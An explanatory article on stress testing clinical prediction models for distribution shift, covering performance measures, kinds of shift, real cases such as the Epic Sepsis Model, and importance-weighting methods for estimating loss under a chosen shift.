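# Stress testing clinical prediction models for distribution shift before deployment

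## What is a stress test of a clinical model, and why is a held-out test set not enough?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses information about a patient to estimate their risk, meaning the probability that they have a disease now or will have some event within a set time. Hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and practices, so a model that predicts well where its developers built it can predict badly elsewhere. A stress test estimates how much worse the predictions would be at another hospital before anyone uses the model on patients there.

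The source data are the patient records or images available to the tester, and the target setting is the hospital, period or population where the model will be used. Any difference between the two is a distribution shift. To run a stress test, the tester chooses one such shift, assembles data that represent it, and evaluates the model's predictions on those data without changing the model.

### From a risk to an alert

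The inputs to a model can be ordinary facts about a patient, such as age, family history, symptoms and blood pressure (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*). *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* mentions two well-known models. EuroSCORE estimates the risk of death after cardiac surgery, and QRISK3 estimates a person's ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke caused by blocked arteries. A classifier of medical images takes an X-ray or a scan instead of a list of facts, but its output is also a score that a doctor can read as a risk.

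A predicted risk changes care only when someone ties an action to it, usually by setting a threshold. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) use the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant before an operation. A common recommendation is to consider advanced surgery when the risk is 10% or more. Choosing that threshold is a medical judgement that it is acceptable to perform up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one that a woman with cancer needs. Hospital software also uses a threshold when it alerts a nurse that a patient's risk has passed a set value.

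Their data cover 894 women, 434 of them with a malignant tumour, and the three measures that depend on a threshold follow from simple counts:

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model places at or above the threshold. ADNEX placed 414 of the 434 there, or 95%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model places below it. Here that was 296 of 460, or 64%.
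- Positive predictive value is the share of patients at or above the threshold who do have the outcome: 414 of 578, or 72%. For a nurse with an alert on the screen this is the figure that counts, since she does not yet know who is ill.

Other measures use the predicted risks themselves and need no threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, which is how well the model ranks patients by risk. It is the probability that a randomly chosen woman with a malignant tumour has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen woman with a benign one. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. ADNEX reached 0.91.

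Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, so about one in five patients with a predicted risk of 20% should have the outcome. ADNEX did less well on calibration, with 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. A model can rank patients well by risk and still be badly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would not change the AUROC, but no woman would then reach the 10% threshold.

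Finally, loss measures the error of a single prediction. One common choice is the squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 if the patient is ill, 0 if not), whose average is the Brier score. A predicted risk of 20% has a loss of 0.64 if the patient turns out to be ill and 0.04 if not. Much of the mathematics of stress testing uses average loss because each patient contributes a separate term that a tester can weight more heavily or leave out, whereas the AUROC is calculated from pairs of patients. But average loss also depends on how common the illness is. A useless model that gives everybody the average risk has a Brier score of 0.25 where half the patients are ill and 0.09 where a tenth are, so a lower loss in a new population doesn't necessarily mean better predictions.

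### What a held-out sample can establish

The usual test is to set aside a random part of the dataset, train the model on the rest, and measure its performance on the part set aside. This catches overfitting, where a model has fitted chance patterns in its training data. But the held-out part resembles the training data because both are random samples of the same dataset.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, put the limit precisely: the held-out test supports a claim about average performance on future data from the same distribution. Write P for the distribution of the source data, x for a patient's inputs, y for the outcome, f(x) for the predicted risk and ℓ for the loss. The held-out average then estimates

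E_P[ ℓ(y, f(x)) ],

the expected loss under P. A hospital that is thinking of adopting the model needs E_Q[ ℓ(y, f(x)) ], where Q is the distribution of its own patients. A larger held-out sample makes the first number more precise and brings it no closer to the second.

Collins and colleagues object to calling the two parts of a random split independent, since both come from the same source. They advise against random splitting in most cases and prefer resampling methods (cross-validation and the bootstrap), which waste less data. These methods give a better estimate of how a model performs on data from the same source, but they don't measure how it would perform after a distribution shift.

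In a 2017 competition, entrants used machine learning to predict from a CT scan whether a person would be diagnosed with lung cancer within a year. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* argues that a winning model that is accurate on held-out scans would most likely not be ready for hospitals. One reason is that the dataset included only smokers without recent problems such as pneumonia. Hospitals also scan nonsmokers and people with such problems, and more scans from the same source would not include them.

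A model can perform much worse on external data than on a held-out test set. Across 13 clinical datasets, *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* found that the usual evaluation overstated accuracy on external data by 20% on average. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reported that five kidney disease models had an AUROC of 1.00 on the internal test set but between 0.48 and 0.58 on another cohort. The second cohort was deliberately unlike the first, and the paper presents the result as an illustration, not an estimate of how the models would perform in a clinic.

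Repeated runs of one training procedure on the same data can also produce models with equal held-out scores that behave differently under shift, a problem D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification. In their experiments, this happened even when the runs differed only in the random seed, an arbitrary number set at the start of training. They found the effect in medical imaging and health-record models as well as outside medicine. Held-out scores therefore give a developer no basis for choosing among such models.

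### Three kinds of shift

*Covariate shift* is a change in the mix of patients or inputs, while the distribution of outcomes given the inputs stays the same. For example, a hospital with mostly old patients might adopt a model built at a hospital with mostly young ones. A 75-year-old with a given history and test results has the same risk at either hospital, but the adopting hospital has more such patients. Average loss can still rise for two reasons. The model may fit old patients badly because its training data included few of them, or old patients may be harder for any model to predict. Better modelling could fix only the first problem.

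Definitions vary on whether the probability of the outcome given the inputs must stay the same. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* proposes dropping this requirement because, in real populations, that probability often changes along with the inputs. That may well be true, but the narrower definition is useful in practice because outcomes of old patients in the source data can stand in for outcomes of old patients elsewhere only if the requirement holds.

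*Prevalence shift*, or label shift, is a change in how often the outcome occurs, with no change in how patients with or without the outcome look. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives seasonal influenza as the example. Influenza patients have the same fever and cough in July as in January, but an emergency department sees far fewer of them in July.

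*Policy shift* is a change in how clinicians act while the patients stay the same. Doctors order a blood lactate test when they suspect sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, so a model trained on hospital records will associate the order itself with sepsis. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* considers a hospital that then decides to order lactate tests more often. An order no longer signals a doctor's suspicion, and the model's predictions get worse even though the patients haven't changed. Models can depend heavily on such signals. The supplement to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* cites a study in which, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the timing of the order mattered more to a predictive model than the result did.

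Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, express a policy shift as a change in P(test order | age, patient history) that does not change the distribution of age and history. A related term in machine learning is concept shift, or concept drift, which means a change in the distribution of the outcome given the inputs. A policy shift often results in concept shift because "lactate ordered" is one of the model's inputs and is associated with a different risk after the policy changes.

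### The same model at two prevalences

Prevalence shift is the easiest of these to work out by hand. Suppose a model has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity at its threshold, and two hospitals each use it on 1,000 patients. The disease affects 10% of patients in the first hospital and 2% in the second.

| Per 1,000 patients | 10% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 20 |
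| True alerts (80% of those) | 80 | 16 |
| Patients without the disease | 900 | 980 |
| False alerts (10% of those) | 90 | 98 |
| All alerts | 170 | 114 |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 14% |

In general, with prevalence π,

PPV = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)).

The unchanged model has the same sensitivity, specificity and AUROC in both hospitals, because the spread of predicted risks has not changed among ill patients or among healthy ones. But nearly half the alerts are correct in the first hospital and only about one in seven is correct in the second, where staff may reasonably start to ignore them.

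A change in prevalence also disrupts calibration. Suppose the predicted risks were correct at 10% prevalence. At 2%, the baseline odds of disease are 1 to 49 instead of 1 to 9, so every patient's odds are multiplied by about 0.18. A patient whose predicted risk is 40% now has a true risk of about 11%. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* notes that prevalence can vary drastically between sites and that calibration is especially vulnerable to this variation.

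The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity carry over, which is what "patients with the outcome look as they did before" means. This assumption is often doubtful. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* that people in hospital tend to be sicker than people at a family doctor's practice. A disease that is rarer at the practice is probably also at an earlier stage there. Sensitivity may then fall along with prevalence, which would make the true figure worse than 14%.

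Butler and colleagues think most shifts in healthcare are joint shifts like these. Some changes fall outside the three kinds, such as a new scanner that produces a different image of the same lung, or a new official definition of sepsis that changes who counts as having it. They also describe an invented case that shows why testers should ask what caused a shift. A sepsis model fails at a second hospital, where the inputs clearly have a different distribution. The investigators assume the patients differ and reweight the data, but performance hardly improves. The hospitals turn out to use different monitoring equipment, which gives different readings for the same patient, so the remedy is to calibrate the measurements.

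### External validation and monitoring

External validation is easy to confuse with a stress test. It measures a fixed model's performance on labelled data (data in which each patient's outcome is known) from another site or period. *Targeted validation* argues that these data should match the population and setting in which the model will be used. If such data exist for the hospital that will use the model, they are better evidence about performance there than any stress test, because they contain all the differences from the development data at once, including those nobody thought of. Collins and colleagues add that performance will vary between places and periods, so no number of validations can prove a model valid everywhere.

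Such data are often missing, though. Subbaswamy and colleagues point to the cost of collecting independent datasets, which is frequently prohibitive, and to a problem of interpretation. If the AUROC drops at a hospital with older patients, other laboratory machines and other testing habits, the drop alone does not reveal which of these caused it, or what to expect at a third hospital. A stress test takes one named difference and estimates its effect. It can also represent conditions that exist nowhere yet, such as next year's testing policy. The price is that its answer holds only for the shift the tester specified. (Machine-learning authors use the term more loosely: for D'Amour and colleagues, testing on data from a new instrument is a stress test too, and there the two activities overlap.)

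Monitoring starts after deployment and compares incoming data and current performance with earlier data and performance. Dolin and colleagues propose a version that tests whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerated amount. Outcomes may arrive late or never, and patients may already have come to harm by the time clinicians notice a decline. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) also leaves monitoring until after deployment, and recommends that developers check missing data, patient subgroups and differences between periods and sites before clinical use.

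### Four ways to build a stress test

A tester can *reweight* the source data, counting some patients more and others less. If people over 75 make up 20% of the source patients and 40% of the target patients, each patient over 75 gets a weight of 2 and each younger patient gets a weight of 0.75.

A tester can *select* part of the data, such as one ward, the most recent year, or a single ethnic group. The selection can also be automated. Subbaswamy and colleagues' method searches for the subset of a given size with the highest average loss, and it can hold the patient population fixed so that only the pattern of test orders varies. Neither reweighting nor selection can represent cases that are missing from the dataset. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that emergency department records cannot give a reliable estimate for an intensive care unit, because some events in intensive care never occur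 in an emergency department.

A tester can go further and *alter* the inputs, for example by adding noise to an image or deleting a laboratory result as if no doctor had ordered it, then compare the model's predictions for each patient before and after the change. This assumes that the change doesn't affect the patient's outcome, which is a safe assumption for a little noise but less safe for heavier changes.

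The last way is to *simulate* patients or images that the source data lack. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) simulates changes in scanner and in patients' recorded sex. The simulated images may not be close enough to real ones, so the paper tests this by comparing the predicted changes in performance with the changes on real images.

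## Which changes have hurt clinical models in use?

Two hospitals differ in hundreds of ways, and a stress test can include only a few of those differences. The best way to choose them is to look at how earlier changes affected real models. Researchers have measured these effects for models that predict sepsis, death, delirium and kidney injury in hospital patients. In several cases, the models performed worse after staff changed what they did or recorded, with little sign that the patients themselves were different.

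### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells electronic record software to a large share of US hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic based the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals then adopted the model.

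*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63. Epic's own documents and related reports gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At Michigan's threshold, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. About one alert in eight was correct. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not promptly given antibiotics, the group an alert could most obviously have helped.

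Epic and Michigan defined sepsis differently, so distribution shift doesn't account for the whole gap. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considers too imprecise.

A later study, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026), ran the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in and around Boston, without showing clinicians the scores. It compared the same scores with three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.85 under the definition for public health surveillance, 0.89 under the one most common in research, and 0.94 under the one for hospital quality reporting. A change of definition alone can therefore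 move the AUROC by 0.09, compared with the gap of 0.13 to 0.20 at Michigan.

Model performance can also differ between hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) applied a single definition at four US health systems, and the original model's AUROC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUROCs in earlier external validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

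Epic released the second version in 2022, and it allows each hospital to tune the model on its own past patients. All four health systems did so before switching it on. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed 227,091 encounters and compared the sites at the threshold that gave each a sensitivity of 60%:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of hospital | One referral centre | One referral centre | Six academic and community hospitals | One safety-net hospital |
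| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at the threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second version did better than the original at every site, and its AUROCs were close to Epic's figures of 0.83 to 0.86. But the sites still differed after local tuning. At Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The two referral centres treat more complicated patients, and more of their sepsis begins after admission, which is harder to predict than sepsis present on arrival.

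The last row of the table concerns laboratories more than patients. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour unless a complete blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. The AUROC therefore overstates how useful the model will be at a hospital where blood counts come back slowly. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations used the second version and more than 100 still used the original.

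### Doctors' suspicions in the data

Lactate orders are only one of the signs in a hospital record that staff were worried about a patient. A nurse may measure blood pressure every fifteen minutes in a patient who looks unwell, but every four hours in one who doesn't. The number of readings then predicts who will die, even if a model ignores their values. Prescriptions can also reveal a suspicion. The original Epic model used antibiotics as an input, although a doctor who prescribes them often already suspects an infection.

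With such inputs, the warning may come too late to be useful. When Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for a lactate test, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. This suggests that the model relied on doctors' decisions to order the test, but Wong and colleagues made a similar comparison at their four health systems and found a drop of 0.02 at most. The restriction at Mass General Brigham may also have changed which patients counted. In the same analysis, the area under the precision-recall curve, which tends to rise as the outcome becomes more common, went up from 0.24 to 0.38. The true drop in AUROC from losing the lactate signal is probably smaller than 0.14, and it may vary a lot between hospitals.

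The other problem is that habits differ between hospitals, which is why Subbaswamy and colleagues vary test ordering in their stress test of a sepsis model. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (Pike, 2026) measured how well such habits transfer. Its three main models predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. The simplest used mostly the latest value of each measurement, the second added trends and variability, and the third added how often and when staff took the measurements.

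Pike scored the models by log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what actually happened, so lower is better. Adding trends reduced the loss by about 0.014 both at the Boston hospital that supplied the training data and at 204 hospitals elsewhere. The timing and frequency of measurements transferred less reliably:

| Training data | Test data | Change in log loss from adding timing and frequency |
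|---|---|---|
| Boston hospital | Later patients at the same hospital | −0.0056 |
| Boston hospital | 204 other hospitals | +0.0011 (95% interval −0.0009 to +0.0036) |
| Many hospitals | Hospitals left out of training | −0.0040 |
| Many hospitals | Boston hospital, earlier patients | −0.0054 |
| Many hospitals | Boston hospital, later patients | −0.0038 |

Timing and frequency helped in every case except when a model trained at one hospital was applied to many others. In that case, the extra inputs made predictions clearly worse when Pike gave each of the new hospitals equal weight. The benefit remained when he cut the multi-hospital training data to the size of the Boston sample, so a larger training set does not explain the difference. He suggests that training at many hospitals exposes a model to many measuring habits, so it depends less on any one of them. That seems plausible, although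 the datasets also differ in their patients and in how they define some variables.

Pike also deleted measurements from the records. Removing the final 12 hours raised the loss of the richest of the three models by 0.032 more than removing the same number of measurements at random. For the model with trends but no timing or frequency, the difference was 0.007. In a separate test, the richest model lost its advantage when he thinned the records to a half or a quarter of their measurements, but regained it when retrained on equally thinned records. The harm therefore came largely from the mismatch between training and use, and a hospital that measures less often could still benefit from a model built under similar conditions.

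Still, these effects are small compared with the drop in performance from moving the model to other hospitals. A model given no information on timing and frequency had an AUROC of 0.870 in Boston and 0.819 at the other hospitals.

### From one kind of hospital to another

In Toronto, the direction in which a model moved between hospitals also mattered. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied 143,049 patients on general medical wards at five academic and two community hospitals. Their model predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. A model trained at the academic hospitals transferred to the community hospitals, but one trained at the community hospitals did not transfer to the academic ones.

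When the community model was used at academic hospitals, its AUROC fell by 0.05 among patients aged 65 or older. Among younger patients, the AUROC rose by 0.07 but the area under the precision-recall curve fell by 0.26. That drop is hard to interpret because a lower death rate among younger patients at the academic hospitals would also reduce the area.

Subasri and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry may arise because community hospitals admit more people from nursing homes. But the academic hospitals also supplied more than twice as many encounters, from more sites, so the academic model may have benefited from more varied data, as Pike's multi-hospital models did. Outcomes may also be harder to predict at academic hospitals, as the Epic results suggest. Whatever the cause, a tester can't assume that successful transfer in one direction predicts success in the other.

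### Changes in tests, codes and years

In February 2015, during the study, two of the Toronto hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Subasri and colleagues detected no shift, even though the same patient could have a different result on the new test.

They did detect shifts at another hospital, where the number of tests for BNP (a marker of heart failure) and D-dimer (a marker of blood clots) fell. With these changes, the AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease, by 0.26 for those with nervous system disease after the BNP change, and by 0.16 for those with digestive disease after the D-dimer change.

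These losses are very large but uncertain, because they are among the worst results across many diagnosis groups, some of them probably small. The paper's error margins come from retraining the model with five random starting points, so they don't include the uncertainty from having few patients in a group. A drop in test orders won't necessarily cause a loss of 0.26.

Hospitals can also change how they record diagnoses. In 2015, US hospitals moved from ICD-9, a system of about 13,000 diagnosis codes, to ICD-10, which has about 68,000. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) examined the effect in MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital. They used 239,246 admissions between 2008 and 2019, trained separate models on each year's data to predict death in hospital, and tested the models on every year.

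The models generally did better on years that used the same coding system as their training data than on years that used the other, even though the researchers had first grouped both sets of codes into common chapters. The death rate was stable throughout, so prevalence shift was not the cause.

The researchers also grouped the years using only the data, without any model's performance. This produced two groups similar to the ones based on performance, and a statistical test confirmed the match. But the test compares only 12 years, and anything else that changed around 2015 could produce the same match. The anonymised dates can also be off by a year. The study is better evidence that something went wrong around the time of the new codes than of how much the codes would hurt a hospital's models.

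A model's ranking of patients can also stay nearly as good for several years. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, built models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals and tested them on data from three or four later years. No AUROC changed significantly. At the community hospital, for instance, the sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.963 in 2018 and 0.956 in 2021. These figures probably overstate performance, because the researchers scored patients at the end of their stay, when the record is fullest. The AUROCs may have stayed stable partly because the researchers had removed inputs that mostly reveal a doctor's suspicion, such as tests that only high-risk patients receive.

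Alerts were less stable. At the community hospital, the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while the share with sepsis was 1.7% in both years. Even if the model had caught every case, at most 14% of its alerts could have been correct in 2018 and 10% in 2021. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues think longer patient records with more observations probably caused the increase. But records also grew at the other hospital, a heart and diabetes centre, where alert rates stayed level.

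At the community hospital, the sepsis and delirium models also became less well calibrated at high predicted risks, while the kidney model's calibration stayed stable. The researchers suspect that the labels explain the difference, because they identified kidney injury from laboratory values but took sepsis and delirium from discharge codes, which can change with coding policy.

Yet they found no significant change in net benefit, a measure that rewards true alerts and penalizes false ones. The low alert thresholds probably explain why. The sepsis threshold was about 2.7%, so a patient needs an alert whether the true risk is 40% or 60%. A threshold that low also implies that the harm of a false alert is only about one thirty-sixth of the benefit of a true one. Several extra false alerts per hundred patients therefore hardly affect net benefit, although they may still burden the staff who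 answer them.

The effect of COVID-19 varied between hospitals. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues describe one hospital that shut down its sepsis alerts after the alert rate more than doubled, but they saw no such surge at their own two hospitals. In Toronto, Subasri and colleagues detected a shift only in April 2020, during the first wave. They also report that updating their model during the pandemic raised its AUROC by 0.44 compared with leaving it alone. Since an AUROC can't exceed 1, the unchanged model's AUROC would have been at most 0.56, which is close to chance. That is hard to believe given how little shift they detected, so the figure is best ignored.

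### Why a detected shift may do no harm

A detector can establish that two sets of patients differ, but the difference may not matter to the model. Take a covariate shift from the source distribution P to a target distribution Q, and write L(x) for the model's average loss on patients with inputs x. The change in average loss is then

Σ_x [Q(x) − P(x)] × L(x).

A shift in patient mix does harm when the patients who become more common are those the model already predicts badly. Suppose patients over 75 go from 20% to 40% of a ward. If the model's average loss is 0.16 for them and 0.08 for younger patients, the overall loss rises from 0.096 to 0.112. If the average loss is 0.10 for both groups, the overall loss stays at 0.10, even if the shift is easy to detect. With enough data, a detector will also pick up differences too small to matter.

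The Toronto detector could also miss a harmful change, because it compares the distribution of the model's outputs before and after a change and doesn't use outcomes. If a new treatment saves many of the patients with high scores, the distribution of scores could stay the same while the predicted risks become too high. For the same reason, the troponin result is more reassuring about the distribution of scores than about their accuracy.

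A tester with time for only a few shifts should probably start with changes in test ordering and a move to a different kind of hospital. If the model uses diagnosis codes, the tester should also include a new coding system. The passage of time is a lower priority, because the AUROCs in Germany changed so little over a few years. But the number of sepsis alerts there grew, which the AUROC alone would not have shown, so a stress test should also count alerts at the threshold the hospital intends to use.

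## How is the loss under a chosen shift estimated?

In *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) use a hypothetical hospital to study changes in test ordering. Half the patients are sick, and doctors order a laboratory test for 73% of the sick patients and 27% of the healthy ones. The paper's model also uses the test result, but the arithmetic is easier with a simpler rule that classifies every tested patient as sick and every untested patient as healthy. This rule is right for 73% of each group, so its accuracy is 73%.

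The hospital then considers a protocol under which healthy patients would get the test as often as sick ones, 73% of the time. There are no records from after the change, so the tester has to estimate the rule's new accuracy from the old ones.

### Splitting the data into parts

Write Y for the disease, O for the test order and L for the laboratory result. The source distribution is then a product of three parts:

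P(Y, O, L) = P(Y) × P(O | Y) × P(L | O, Y).

These parts describe how common the disease is, how often doctors test sick and healthy patients, and what results the tests give. The protocol changes only the middle part. Replacing P(O | Y) with the new testing rates Q(O | Y), and leaving the rest alone, gives the shifted distribution:

Q(Y, O, L) = P(Y) × Q(O | Y) × P(L | O, Y).

Subbaswamy and colleagues split the data in the same way for their sepsis model, with demographics and disease status as the fixed part.

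### Weighting the patients

Importance weighting, the standard form of reweighting, multiplies each patient's loss by the ratio of the new probability of that patient's data to the old one. The parts that don't change cancel out of the ratio:

E_Q[ℓ] = E_P[w × ℓ], where w = Q(O | Y) / P(O | Y).

With n patients in the source data, the estimate is the sum of w × ℓ over all patients, divided by n. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average loss is the error rate. For 10,000 patients, the calculation looks like this:

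| | Patients in the records | Weight | Weighted count | Rule's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, tested | 3,650 | 1 | 3,650 | Right |
| Sick, untested | 1,350 | 1 | 1,350 | Wrong |
| Healthy, tested | 1,350 | 0.73 / 0.27 = 2.7 | 3,650 | Wrong |
| Healthy, untested | 3,650 | 0.27 / 0.73 = 0.37 | 1,350 | Right |

Accuracy falls from 73% to 50%, no better than tossing a coin. If the rule raised an alert for everyone it called sick, the weighted counts imply that alerts would rise from 5,000 to 7,300 and the share that were correct would fall from 73% to 50%.

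*Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) credits early work on such weights for covariate shift to Shimodaira, who used them to fit models rather than to test them. Thams and colleagues point out that the tester needs only each patient's loss, not access to the model. A hospital could therefore stress test a proprietary model, such as Epic's, using stored scores and outcomes.

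Uneven weights make the estimate less precise, because a few patients represent many. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here, 10,000 patients carry about as much information as 6,500 equally weighted ones, a modest reduction. But if doctors had tested only 1% of healthy patients before the change, each of those patients would need a weight of 73, and the effective sample size would be about 370.

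In practice, doctors consider many things before they order a test, so the tester has to estimate the old testing probabilities with a statistical model, and any errors in that model affect the weights. Hospitals may also not know which untested patients were sick. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) offers an estimator for covariate shift when past decisions determined whose outcomes are known. On intensive care records, its estimates tracked the true loss more closely than those from methods that dealt with only the shift or only the missing outcomes.

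### Why the tester must say which part changes

Under the new protocol, 73% of patients are tested, up from 50%. A tester who knew only this increase might treat it as a covariate shift and weight tested patients by 1.46 and untested patients by 0.54. The estimated accuracy would then stay at 73%, 23 percentage points too high.

The error comes from assuming that a tested patient is as likely to be sick as before. In the old records, 73% of tested patients were sick. Under the protocol, only 50% would be, because many more healthy people would be tested. The same rise in testing could have come from a sicker group of patients or from a different ordering policy, and the cause can't be determined from the testing rate alone.

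It could also come from a fault in the data. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured the error caused by confusing the two, using a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. They estimated the model's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 1. When they increased the share of inactive users, the weighted estimate differed from the true score by 0.01 on average, while the estimate that assumed no change differed by 0.12.

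They then set the recorded activity of a random half of users to zero, as if a data feed had failed. This time the weighted estimate was off by 0.16, while assuming no change was off by only 0.09. Many users with a false zero were still active and likely to stay, but the weights treated them like people who had really stopped listening. Reweighting can therefore be less accurate than assuming no change if the tester is wrong about the cause of the shift. The same problem could arise in a hospital if a broken link to the laboratory made tested patients look untested.

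### When the result describes a new policy

The calculation estimates what the average loss would be if P(O | Y) became Q(O | Y), but a hospital wants to know what would happen if it adopted the protocol. The two results match only under conditions that Subbaswamy and colleagues take from causal inference. In short, the records must include the factors that affect both the test order and anything the order influences, and the tester must hold those factors fixed.

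Suppose the few healthy patients who used to get the test were those who looked unwell, but nobody recorded how they looked. Some of them would have abnormal results for other reasons. Reweighting counts each of these healthy patients 2.7 times, which assumes that the additional healthy patients tested under the protocol would look just as unwell. Many of the additional patients would look fine and have normal results, so a model that uses the results might do better under the protocol than estimated. The crude rule avoids this problem because its errors depend only on whether a patient is sick and whether they had the test.

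Leaving out a factor that the records do contain causes a similar problem. Suppose half the healthy patients are old, and doctors test 40% of the old ones and 14% of the young ones, for an average of 27%. Applying the weights from the table without regard to age raises the share of old people among the healthy from 50% to 65%, even though ordering more tests can't change patients' ages. Thams and colleagues note that one can still calculate a loss for such a shift, but it no longer represents a realistic change in testing. Including age among the fixed factors and calculating the weights from testing rates at each age solves the problem.

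The fixed factors must also come before the test. A disease the patient already has on arrival meets this condition, but death within thirty days may not, because a test can lead to treatment that saves the patient. Holding deaths fixed while changing who gets tested would then rule out the benefit the hospital hopes to get from testing.

### What no weight can supply

If doctors had never tested a healthy patient, the records would contain no tested healthy patients to weight, and their weight would be 0.73 divided by zero. Statisticians call this a lack of support. It is why emergency department records can't replace intensive care records.

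The calculation may not fail in an obvious way. A program that computes a weight for each patient in the file would give the sick patients a weight of 1 and the untested healthy patients a weight of 0.27, then report an average loss as usual. The average weight can be a warning sign, because it should be close to 1 but here would be 0.635. The shortfall of 0.365 is the share of the new population that the old records do not cover.

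More often, a group is present but tiny. The earlier example with a 1% testing rate has support, but 50 tested patients have to represent 3,650. The model's errors on those 50 may also differ from its errors on the patients they represent. The tester can choose a smaller shift or find more data.

### Shifts in log-odds

Choosing the new testing rates directly, as the tester has done so far, becomes awkward when the rate depends on age, symptoms and several other factors. Thams and colleagues instead add a number, δ, to the log-odds of testing. If p is the probability that a patient gets the test, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, while 73% and 27% have log-odds of about 1 and −1. The protocol therefore sets δ to 2 for healthy patients and 0 for sick patients.

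Shifting an event's log-odds cannot push its probability below 0 or above 1. Log-odds also put common and rare events on a more comparable scale. Adding 10 percentage points to a 60% probability is a moderate change, but adding the same amount to a probability of 1 in 10,000 makes the event about a thousand times more common.

The tester can use one δ for everyone or separate values for sick and healthy patients, and can make the change depend on age. A single δ for everyone corresponds to exactly one overall testing rate, whatever the pattern of testing in the source data. Clinicians can therefore describe a shift in familiar terms, such as a drop in testing from 20% to 15%, and a computer can find the matching δ.

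Differences between real hospitals give some idea of what size of shift is reasonable. Subbaswamy and colleagues found that one hospital ordered a laboratory test for 11% of patients, while another in the same network, with similar patients, ordered it for 23%. The log-odds of these overall rates differ by about 0.9, so a shift of 1 is realistic for at least some tests, although two hospitals are not much evidence about the usual range.

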